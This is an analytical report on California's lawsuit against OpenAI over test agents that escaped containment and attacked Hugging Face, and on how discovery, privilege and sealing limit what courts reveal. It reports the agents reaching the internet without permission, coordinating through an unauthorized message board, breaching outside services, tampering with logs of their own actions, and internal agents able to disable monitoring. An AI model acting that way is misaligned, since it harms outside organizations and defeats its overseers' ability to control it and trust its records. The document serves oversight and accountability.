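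The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, although OpenAI had said weeks earlier that the model was a prototype for internal use only. The mistake may just be loose wording by a press office, but the difference matters legally because consumer-protection law is easiest to apply to something a company sells.

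Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of August 24. Other attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A preservation request does not itself give investigators any records, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it deleted something in the ordinary course of business. Any records OpenAI gave Alabama do not appear to have become public.

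In 2025 California Attorney General Rob Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring, and he signed a binding agreement in which the company made security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, quotes Bonta as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He opened a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena also covered other security incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California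 Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

Less than seven weeks later, Bonta sued. The BBC reported that his suit appeared to be the first by a US state over the attack.

### The claims and the orders California wants

The 31-page complaint is against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC (the for-profit company) and up to 100 unnamed defendants. California's main claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it tested them.

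California also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share. Arntz (2026), in *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*, explains that the shared right is the ability to use property, including computer systems, safely. At a press conference, Bonta named the power grid, financial institutions and medical institutions as possible targets for AI agents.

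The nuisance claim doesn't require the state to connect internal records to consumers, which is difficult for the FTC, because even a company that never bought anything from OpenAI has an interest in keeping strangers' agents off its servers. But Hugging Face is only one company, so the state will probably have to persuade a judge either that the risk to everyone else with an internet connection is itself an interference, or that the other incidents affected enough people. The New Mexico judge who found in August that Meta had created a public nuisance was ruling on platforms that large numbers of children already used.

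The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. OpenAI says it has already made many changes. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A court order could impose similar rules that OpenAI could not drop if they became expensive, and the state could ask the judge to punish violations.

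California is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. Eighty incidents, each counted once against each of the two named companies, would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each person who read a misleading statement could produce a far larger figure. The state also wants restitution and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. Those profits may be hard to identify, since OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, later became a product, but much of its value is presumably unrelated to the hacking test.

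California alleges all of its facts "based on information and belief", the weakest grade of evidence described earlier, but some have stronger support than that label suggests. The attorney general's office knows first-hand what OpenAI told it and what documents it received, and OpenAI has published admissions about several other points.

### Warnings before the attack

California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's August report.

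In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents. Axios reports that the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. On July 4, the agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team opened an incident the next day. It closed off some of the agents' routes and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests then resumed. The attack on Hugging Face began within days.

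These facts are strong evidence for California because OpenAI published them against its own interest and is unlikely to dispute them. California's lawyers will presumably quote the blog post, where OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", rather than the technical report, where it wrote only that they "could have".

The evidence fits missed warnings better than ignored ones. Staff reviewed the June alert but made the wrong decision. OpenAI says that the leaders who responded to the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May. Messages between the two teams could confirm this account, or could show that someone raised the alarm and a manager chose to continue, but none of them are public.

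California's complaint may misstate how OpenAI discovered the attack. It says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's August account, an internal alert on July 19 led it to the agents' activity, which it connected to Hugging Face on July 20. It then notified Hugging Face. The two versions are compatible if "informed" refers to Hugging Face's public report of July 16. Either way, several days passed before OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

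Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Musk and the families of injured users have made similar accusations, and Bonta's is still an allegation. The best evidence for it is the decision to restart the tests in July, but OpenAI says that it had tested the environment and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. A record of why staff restarted the tests, and whether anybody proposed waiting, would be better evidence of the company's priorities than the outcome is.

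### Promises about monitoring

California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. According to Arntz, the state says OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not monitor models' reasoning in real time in the training and test environments involved.

OpenAI has admitted that before the attack it monitored the reasoning of models in many of its most advanced training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It added that the monitoring system in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This helps California show that monitoring would have made a difference, but it does not prove that the monitors OpenAI had in early July would have caught the agents, because the company improved its methods during the investigation.

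The remaining question is what OpenAI promised. If it told the public that it watched all such tests continuously, its own report contradicts that statement. If it described monitoring in general terms, or only for released products, the state has a harder case. Anyone can check this without a subpoena, because any statement that misled the public was made publicly. That makes the allegation about policies one of the easier ones to test, and a judge could decide much of it by comparing documents.

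It is less clear which "internal policies" California means. The state complains that OpenAI gave it almost nothing except public material, so the state may be relying on policies that OpenAI has published or described, such as its framework for preparing for severe risks. The broader charge stays near the bottom of the scale until the state identifies a rule and the decision that broke it.

California says that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections from models while experimenting with them, and OpenAI acknowledged this on July 21. Reducing refusals has an obvious purpose in a hacking test, so the admission alone does not show carelessness. The state's better argument is that a company that removes one protection should strengthen the others. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models could reduce the tendency to attack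 infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same kind of test.

California cites another OpenAI publication, about agents doing everyday work. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that its internally deployed agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is good evidence of a weakness in how OpenAI supervised those agents, but "were able to" doesn't establish how often they did so, or whether they did so at all outside a deliberate test.

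### What "over 80" means

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint.

An admission to a regulator is strong evidence, but the public has only the state's paraphrase of this one, and the wording varies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that the number is "over 80" in the complaint and "at least 80" in the state's press release. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). These differences are small, and OpenAI's spokesperson has not publicly denied the number. OpenAI probably gave the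 state a figure slightly above 80.

It is much harder to say what OpenAI was counting. "Lost control" may be the state's phrase or the company's. OpenAI was probably counting incidents, because a count of agents would have passed 80 in July alone. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But nobody has published the rule OpenAI used to separate one incident from the next. The Hugging Face attack could count as one or as several, since the agents also entered other companies' services and OpenAI's own systems.

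In a September statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI conceded that it and other developers "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", meaning behavior that departs from what the developer intended. The incidents OpenAI has disclosed include both the break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", which may have affected nothing outside the company. If the 80 include both kinds, the total is a poor measure of danger.

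The rate of incidents also cannot be calculated, because OpenAI has not published how many tests or agents it ran, or even which period the figure covers. Eighty losses of control would mean containment was failing routinely if there were a thousand test runs, but would be a very low rate if there were ten million, though a single serious attack might still be unacceptable. The figure cannot be compared with other developers' figures either, unless they count incidents the same way and search equally hard. OpenAI spent months searching its old records after July, and a company that searches harder will find more incidents even if its models behave no worse.

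The selection is more puzzling because tens of thousands of potential incidents, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared to a flood, were already under examination in September. Some were Anthropic's, and many may have been trivial. Still, someone at OpenAI must have decided which of the company's own incidents counted as a loss of control. The criteria they used would be more informative than the total.

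The gap between 80 and 27 shows that OpenAI told the state about more incidents than it had told the public. OpenAI was not necessarily concealing the others. It may still have been investigating some cases or warning the affected organizations, and it may have left out minor ones. In July, OpenAI had described finding only "a small number of cases" in which its models used other people's exposed credentials. That statement covered one type of behavior early in a review, so the later figure does not make it false, but it would have given readers a poor idea of how many incidents OpenAI would eventually report to California.

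### What OpenAI gave the state

California's suit against OpenAI centers on the accusation that the company obstructed the state's investigation, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. Those messages described selected incidents only in general terms. The state also says OpenAI refused to provide details about "the full universe of incidents" it knew of.

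The attorney general's office knows first-hand what records it received, and the state would be embarrassed if OpenAI could prove it had sent thousands of internal documents. The office's description of the records therefore deserves more trust than an ordinary allegation. The conclusion that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation is a matter of interpretation. Six or seven weeks is a short time in a dispute over a broad subpoena, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for some redactions, such as hiding security flaws that other companies had not yet fixed. According to the BBC, OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive to Bonta's office.

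If California's description is right, it also shows that the state knew little when it sued. Messages to outsiders probably don't discuss whether to stop a test. The complaint's figures for agents match those in the METR and Redwood report. Its counts of roughly 17,600 actions by the attackers and two weeks of full-time repair work by Hugging Face's security team describe the victim's side of the attack. Apart from the figure of over 80, little in the reported allegations seems to depend on records that only OpenAI could supply.

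This helps explain the timing of the suit. Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena. He sued instead, which gave him access to discovery but also gave OpenAI a chance to have the case dismissed before it has to produce anything.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that most of the cases the company had identified were of low severity, with limited or no impact. That may well be true, but the public cannot check it without a list of the cases, and several of the others could still be serious. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data, and rated two of them "critical". *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened. If OpenAI finds its worst cases late, the low severity of most known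 cases is not very reassuring.

Pusateri also pointed to the company's openness since July. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created its disclosure framework. Much of this is easy to confirm. OpenAI disclosed more about the attack than most companies would about a security failure, and it took the unusual step of giving outside researchers the agents' raw reasoning. The publications answer the charge of secrecy about Hugging Face better than they answer the same charge about the other incidents. They do little to rebut the claim that earlier assurances were misleading, since a company can be candid after an accident about something it had described too favorably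 before.

The spokesperson also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. The BBC noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google have all said their models carried out similar attacks. Johnson adds that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If weak containment is common, OpenAI can argue that it followed industry practice. That argument bears on whether its testing was unfair, but not on whether its statements were accurate. Bonta also had an obvious reason to begin with OpenAI, because the Hugging Face attack was the most serious that any developer had disclosed when he opened his investigation.

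As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no ruling in the case, and OpenAI does not appear to have filed its answer in court. Nobody from the company has testified publicly about the attack.

### Other suits by nonprofits and states

Two private suits in San Francisco Superior Court also concern agents that escaped during testing. In one, a legal nonprofit accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime law through the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny. Computer-crime laws generally target people who knowingly enter a system without permission, so the nonprofit will probably have to explain how OpenAI could have known about an intrusion that OpenAI says it discovered a week later. The May and June warnings could also matter here, although knowing that agents had reached the internet is different from knowing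 that they were inside a particular company's servers.

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed the other suit on November 12 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same state law as Bonta's main claim but asks only for court orders. The groups describe attempts by agents to hack a university's digital library, access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They support these examples with news articles, so the complaint is useful as a list of known incidents but is weak evidence of what happened inside the companies. Because the suit also names OpenAI's competitors, it addresses OpenAI's objection to being singled out. If the case survives, the groups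 could ask five developers for the same kinds of records, which would make comparison easier than it is with one company's count.

Other state suits concern ChatGPT as a product. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before the Hugging Face attack. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and "suppressing internal safety warnings". In the complaint, the Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes all other allegations, including the one about suppressed warnings, on information and belief.

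Florida wants a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance and hold Altman personally liable. By August the case was before a federal judge, Aileen Cannon, and OpenAI was trying to keep it away from a state jury, according to AInauten's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A dispute over which court should hear a case can delay discovery for months without producing evidence about the company.

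A group of states filed another consumer-protection suit in Arkansas on October 14. Boone counted at least eight states suing OpenAI by mid-November. The states contend that its chatbots harm children and deceive adults, partly by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. They most need the records that the Raines and other families are seeking. These claims have little to do with an internal prototype that no customer ever used, and the states would struggle to justify demanding its test logs.

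## What keeps internal records from the public

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gave the state a way to compel records it did not get with a subpoena. But OpenAI can withhold some of them as irrelevant or privileged, much of what it produces may go only to the state's lawyers, and a settlement could end the process at any time. Federal rules set these limits in the suits by Musk, Apple and the news organizations. The main obstacles are similar in state court, where California and the Raines sued, though the details differ.

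### Relevance and proportionality

Federal Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to material that is relevant and proportional. According to the University of Iowa's text of the rule, courts judge proportionality by weighing the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. The access factor usually favors the plaintiff, since only the developer holds its test logs, while the burden factor usually favors the developer.

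In a separate suit in Texas, Musk's companies X and xAI accuse Apple and OpenAI of shutting xAI's chatbot, Grok, out of the iPhone by building ChatGPT into it. They sought OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have included Grok too. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) denied the request on grounds of relevance and proportionality. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded a competitor. Even if it were relevant, he wrote, the companies would first have to try less sensitive sources, which they had not done.

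A plaintiff can overcome a relevance objection by showing that the requested record relates to a claim, as Musk did with the documents about Altman's firing. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to provide them, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

A company's search for records may miss important ones because the two sides usually negotiate whose files it will search and with which terms. If neither side names an engineer who opposed a launch, that engineer's messages may never surface. In the Texas case, xAI asked at a hearing to add Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment Team, to the list of people whose files would be searched, and Judge Ray gave OpenAI a week to object.

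A company also only has to produce records in its "possession, custody, or control". OpenAI argued that this excluded employees' direct messages on X, because California law bars employers from requesting access to workers' social media accounts. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang still ordered OpenAI to produce some of the messages, according to SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang State Law Prohibiting Employers Access to Employees Social Media*.

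In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs Greg Brockman's private journal, which had come to light in Musk's case. *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes her finding that the witness OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf was not properly prepared. A plaintiff who wins the right to question a company can still learn little if the witness does not know the answers.

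### Privilege and reviews run by lawyers

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. An engineer who told a company lawyer about a skipped test can refuse to describe that conversation but cannot refuse to say whether the test took place.

A separate rule protects "work product", the documents that a party or its representatives prepare in anticipation of litigation. An opponent can sometimes obtain these by showing that it has a substantial need for them and can't reasonably get the same information elsewhere. Even then, the judge must protect the lawyers' opinions and legal theories from disclosure.

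OpenAI has claimed privilege over records about its deletion of the Books1 and Books2 datasets. In October 2025 Wang rejected the claim for most of the disputed Slack messages and emails because they were not legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). Her November order also covered communications with OpenAI's lawyers. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* lists three grounds for her finding that OpenAI had given up the privilege: it had disclosed one of its reasons for the deletion, kept changing its position, and put its good faith at issue by denying willful infringement.

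Judge Sidney Stein reversed the November order on February 6, 2026. "Simply put, OpenAI did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege," he wrote, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026). The authors can still use the messages that were never legal advice, but OpenAI can now withhold the communications that may contain its fullest explanation of the deletion.

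Developers may also have lawyers direct the investigation of an accident. The best-known ruling on such reviews followed a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, which already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to investigate incidents. After the breach, the bank and its outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same work, but under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to the law firm, and the report later went to the bank's board, its regulators, its auditor and dozens of employees.

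Customers suing Capital One asked for Mandiant's report. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia considered whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report anyway. Litigation was clearly likely, but Capital One could not show that the report would have been different without that prospect, so the judge ordered the bank to produce it.

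Other courts have given companies more protection. After a data breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers, and a judge largely protected the second. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* favors a more flexible approach, which protects a review if preparing for litigation was a key reason for it, even if it wasn't the only one.

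A developer whose agent escapes from a test has to find out how, whether or not anyone sues. So under the Capital One approach, the engineers' review would probably go to the plaintiffs, while a separate memo on the company's legal exposure would probably stay private.

Privilege can also limit what a company tells a jury. OpenAI had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and Musk objected that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation. Judge Gonzalez Rogers wanted to avoid a "mini-trial" on the investigation, so the trial did not test its findings.

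### Protective orders and sealing

Capital One's customers won access to the Mandiant report, but the public did not, because the judge ordered the company to produce it under a protective order. Rule 26(c) allows such an order for "good cause", including to protect confidential research or commercial information. In large cases the two sides often agree on one order that lets each mark documents as confidential, so the judge may never have considered whether a particular document should be secret.

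Plaintiffs in other lawsuits can sometimes obtain material covered by a protective order. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the Ninth Circuit said it strongly favored giving discovery material to litigants in related lawsuits. MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs deposition transcripts from Musk's case. Such a ruling saves the new plaintiffs time, but the transcripts may remain confidential.

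The public is more likely to see an internal document once it is filed in court. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that a party usually needs only good cause to seal a document attached to a discovery motion, but needs "compelling reasons" supported by specific facts to seal one attached to a motion for summary judgment. A message can therefore stay sealed during a discovery dispute and become public later if it is used in a summary judgment motion.

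The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Civil Local Rules* (2025) require the party that wants secrecy to justify it. For example, if a plaintiff files a message that OpenAI has marked confidential, the message is temporarily sealed, and OpenAI has seven days to explain what injury disclosure would cause and why a narrower step, such as blacking out a name, would not be enough. If OpenAI misses the deadline, the judge may unseal the message without further notice.

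The public has an even stronger claim to see records at trial, because keeping them secret would require a judge to close a public courtroom or ask jurors to rely on evidence that nobody else can see. In *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California required lawyers in Musk's case to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. She also denied most of one set of requests to seal pretrial papers, but let Musk black out a single sentence. This is a large part of why the public has seen more of OpenAI's records from Musk's case than from the injury suits, which have not reached trial.

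### Trade secrets and security

A judge can make a company produce trade secrets in discovery but restrict who sees them, for example by letting only outside experts inspect source code on a computer the developer controls. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Can't Keep For-Profit Shift Docs From Musk*, reports that OpenAI had to produce planning documents despite arguing that they could influence a future takeover bid by Musk.

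Trade secret claims are more effective at keeping records from the public. The Ninth Circuit cited preventing the release of trade secrets as an example of a compelling reason to seal a document. But a company generally has to black out the sensitive lines and release the rest. In *U.S. Ethernet Innovations, LLC v. Acer, Inc. et al*, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to seal whole documents merely because they contained some source code.

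Security claims require a similar distinction. A judge would have good reason to hide the method an agent used to escape, but the date of the first alert and the name of the manager who restarted the test would not help an attacker. The Tumbler Ridge judge made this kind of distinction when she allowed redactions of weapons advice but ordered the release of the other chats. Describing a flaw also becomes less dangerous once everyone has fixed it, so a valid claim of secrecy may expire.

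### Lost and deleted records

A company must preserve records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Federal Rule 37(e) applies if the company fails to take reasonable steps to do so and, as a result, loses electronic data that it cannot replace. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the missing data was unfavorable to the company, require a finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the information. Even gross negligence is not enough, according to the official notes to the 2015 version in the US District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*.

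A plaintiff often needs evidence about why a record disappeared, and the company's lawyers may have had privileged conversations on that subject. Timing also matters, because the duty to preserve evidence is much clearer after a suit is filed. OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2 before the authors sued, so the authors would have to show that it already expected a suit. The news organizations' complaint about deleted ChatGPT logs partly concerns data from after they sued.

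Courts do sometimes find intent. In 2023 Judge James Donato, who was handling the game developer Epic's antitrust case against Google, found that the company had let employees decide whether to save chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. He concluded that Google had meant to keep the evidence out of the litigation, and jurors were later told that they could hold the missing chats against the company.

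The simplest remedy for a deleted record is to find another copy. Musk's lawyers knew of a "self-deleting" memo about Brockman that OpenAI's directors had reviewed before firing Altman. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reports that the lawyers had no reason to think the memo still existed until Ilya Sutskever's deposition. Hixson ordered Sutskever to produce it, and MLex (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order.

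Rule 37(e) is harder to apply when an AI agent changes the records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with logs of their own actions, but this does not mean that anyone at OpenAI intended to hide evidence. A court would more likely focus on whether the company took reasonable steps to store the logs where its agents could not reach them.

### Settlement and arbitration

The parties to an ordinary lawsuit can usually settle without a judge's approval. Protective orders often require each side to return or destroy the other's confidential documents afterward. Garcia, for example, settled with Character.AI and Google before a jury could see any records she had obtained.

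Class actions are an exception. A judge must approve a class settlement because it binds people who did not negotiate it, which is why the terms of Anthropic's $1.5 billion agreement with authors are public. But the judge reviews whether the deal is fair and does not decide every disputed fact. Settling with one plaintiff also does not stop another from demanding the same documents, if the company still has them.

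An arbitration clause can keep a dispute out of court. The Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce such a clause, including one in the terms a user accepts when opening an account. In arbitration, the parties usually exchange fewer documents, and the hearing is private. The parent who testified to the Senate accused Character.AI of insisting on arbitration.

An arbitration clause normally binds only people who agreed to it. A copyright owner whose books a developer copied, or a family whose child was shot by a chatbot's user, may never have accepted any terms. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a worker's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing the employer. Minors can often cancel their contracts, and a company can lose its right to arbitrate by fighting in court first.

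### How long four disclosures took

The time between an internal event and its disclosure roughly shows how much these limits matter. The table counts calendar months, so each figure may be off by almost a month. Some delays could also be shorter than listed if an obscure filing disclosed the event earlier.

| Disclosure | Event | First public appearance | First clear appearance in a court record | Main causes of delay |
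|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India before a safety review | About November 2022 | June 2024, in the press: 19 months | May 2026, in trial testimony: 42 months | Few people knew, Microsoft denied it, and Musk's case took 21 months to reach the testimony |
| One week of testing for GPT-4o | May 2024 | July 2024, in the press: 2 months | October 2025, in the Raines' amended complaint: 17 months | Insiders feared retaliation, and the Raines had no reason to sue before Adam's death |
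| Anthropic's library of pirated books | June 2021, when it downloaded LibGen | June 2025, in Judge Alsup's detailed account: 48 months | The same: 48 months | Outsiders lacked the download records, and the authors did not sue until August 2024 |
| OpenAI's "over 80" losses of control | July 2026 for the Hugging Face attack; most other dates are unpublished | November 2026, in California's complaint: 4 months | The same: 4 months | OpenAI gave the figure to the state, which published it when it sued |

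Fortune (2023) reported that users in India complained about a strange Microsoft chatbot months before its wider launch. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, Microsoft said it had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. People outside the company could see the odd behavior, but they couldn't tell which model was responsible or whether anyone had reviewed it.

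A New York Times report on warnings from OpenAI insiders made the missing review public. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* says that Microsoft told the Times GPT-4 was not involved, then confirmed its use after a New Yorker investigation. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, reportedly heard about the deployment only informally, after a board meeting.

Discovery first revealed the details in only one of the four cases, that of the pirated library. The authors sued Anthropic 38 months after the LibGen download, and Alsup's ruling followed ten months later. Secrecy during the lawsuit can therefore explain at most about a fifth of the 48-month delay. In the India and GPT-4o cases, insiders told journalists about their claims long before those claims appeared in court.

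These four disclosures can't establish how long internal records typically take to become public, because they exclude records that never come out. The delay given for the "over 80" incidents is also probably too short for some of them, since OpenAI has not said when the earliest took place.

### Does fear of discovery make staff write less?

Some lawyers and companies argue that broad discovery makes organizations less safe. If engineers expect a jury to read their messages, they may raise a concern by phone or not at all. Managers then have fewer written warnings to act on, and investigators have fewer records to examine after an accident.

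The best evidence for this comes from companies that suffer data breaches, which often face lawsuits. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often limited what investigators wrote, told them not to recommend improvements, and restricted who inside the company could read their conclusions. A company that follows such advice may keep a report from the engineers who could use it to prevent another breach.

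The Capital One ruling may strengthen this incentive. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure ordered of data breach incident response report prepared for outside counsel* notes that the magistrate judge treated the report's wide distribution as a sign that the bank wanted it mainly for business and regulatory reasons. JD Supra's *Capital One court sends mixed signals* warns of conflicting incentives for companies that want to plan ahead for breaches, because Capital One's existing contract with Mandiant counted against the bank. Both articles give lawyers' advice and do not measure how companies responded.

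In a 2024 antitrust ruling, Judge Amit Mehta described how Google had trained employees to avoid creating damaging records and to copy lawyers on sensitive messages. The ruling is good evidence that fear of litigation can change how an AI developer behaves, although the training concerned competition law, not model safety.

Sutskever's case is less clear. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He seems to have feared exposure in general more than a future lawsuit, and he still wrote the memo.

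In *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), however, Joanna Schwartz surveyed and interviewed hospital staff who handled risk and patient safety, and found that hospitals had become more open about errors despite the threat of lawsuits. She also found that hospitals used information from malpractice claims to find problems they had missed. But hospital staff may be candid partly because many states shield hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors from discovery, a protection that AI developers lack.

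Developers' employees have also kept putting their views in writing. A month after New Mexico sued Meta, two of the company's senior safety staff objected in writing to underage romantic characters, which is some evidence against the idea that litigation silences staff. Brockman privately wrote in 2017 that if OpenAI soon became a for-profit company after promising otherwise, "then it was a lie", according to Bloomberg Government, but his journal is little evidence of how people behave when they expect a lawsuit.

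These examples cannot settle the question, because a warning that somebody decided not to write leaves no record to count. There is much stronger evidence that lawyers change how companies write and share formal reviews after an accident than that engineers stop warning each other in everyday messages. A developer can reduce the effect on formal reviews by doing what Target did and letting engineers write and circulate a full technical account while lawyers prepare their own analysis separately, though a jury may then see the engineers' account.

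## What proceedings can and cannot show about internal use

Privilege, sealing and settlement matter only once somebody has opened a case. When a developer uses a model only internally, there is often no case to open, because anything that goes wrong happens on its own systems and in front of its own staff.

To judge how risky such use is, an outsider would want to know which models are running, what they can access, what work they do, who or what monitors them, what review they passed before staff began to rely on them, and what has gone wrong so far. The table shows what each kind of proceeding had publicly revealed about these six questions by early December 2026, with the grade of evidence in parentheses.

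| Question | Musk v. OpenAI | Injury suits | Copyright and trade-secret suits | FTC demands | State attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Nothing | Nothing | An OpenAI engineer had an AI agent, model unknown (employee's message) | Nothing public | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, in hacking tests (company's publication) |
| What access? | Nothing | Nothing | The agent could run a circuit simulator (employee's message) | Nothing public | Agents reached the internet without permission (company's publication) |
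| What work? | xAI had used OpenAI's models (testimony) | Nothing | Testing circuit designs (employee's message) | Nothing public | Hacking tests (company's publication) |
| What monitoring? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing public | Nobody monitored the models' reasoning in those tests (company's publication) |
| What review? | Only reviews before public release (testimony) | Only tests before public release (press reports, allegations) | Nothing | Nothing public | OpenAI tested the environment before resuming (company's statement) |
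| What incidents? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing public | Over 80 losses of control in testing (admission to a regulator, paraphrased by the state) |

Most of the answers come from California's suit, and none is a court's finding. Nearly all of the answers from that suit repeat what OpenAI had published before the state sued. Only the number of incidents seems to have come from the state's own questions.

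The answers also mostly concern tests of how well models can hack. The proceedings have revealed very little about the other agents that employees use every day to write code and run experiments. The main exception is OpenAI's statement, cited in California's complaint, that internally deployed agents were able to disable monitoring.

The FTC's files are confidential, so it may know much more than its column shows. The fullest public account of incidents at Anthropic comes from the company's filing for investors, not from any proceeding.

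### Why there is usually no plaintiff

A lawsuit against a developer requires someone whose rights it has violated. When a company sells a chatbot, that person may be a user, a user's relative or a customer who relied on its advertising. When engineers use an agent on their own company's code, the developer operates the agent and owns whatever it breaks, so it would have to sue itself, which it will not do. It also employs all the witnesses. If it has told the public nothing about the agent, nobody can accuse it of lying about the agent.

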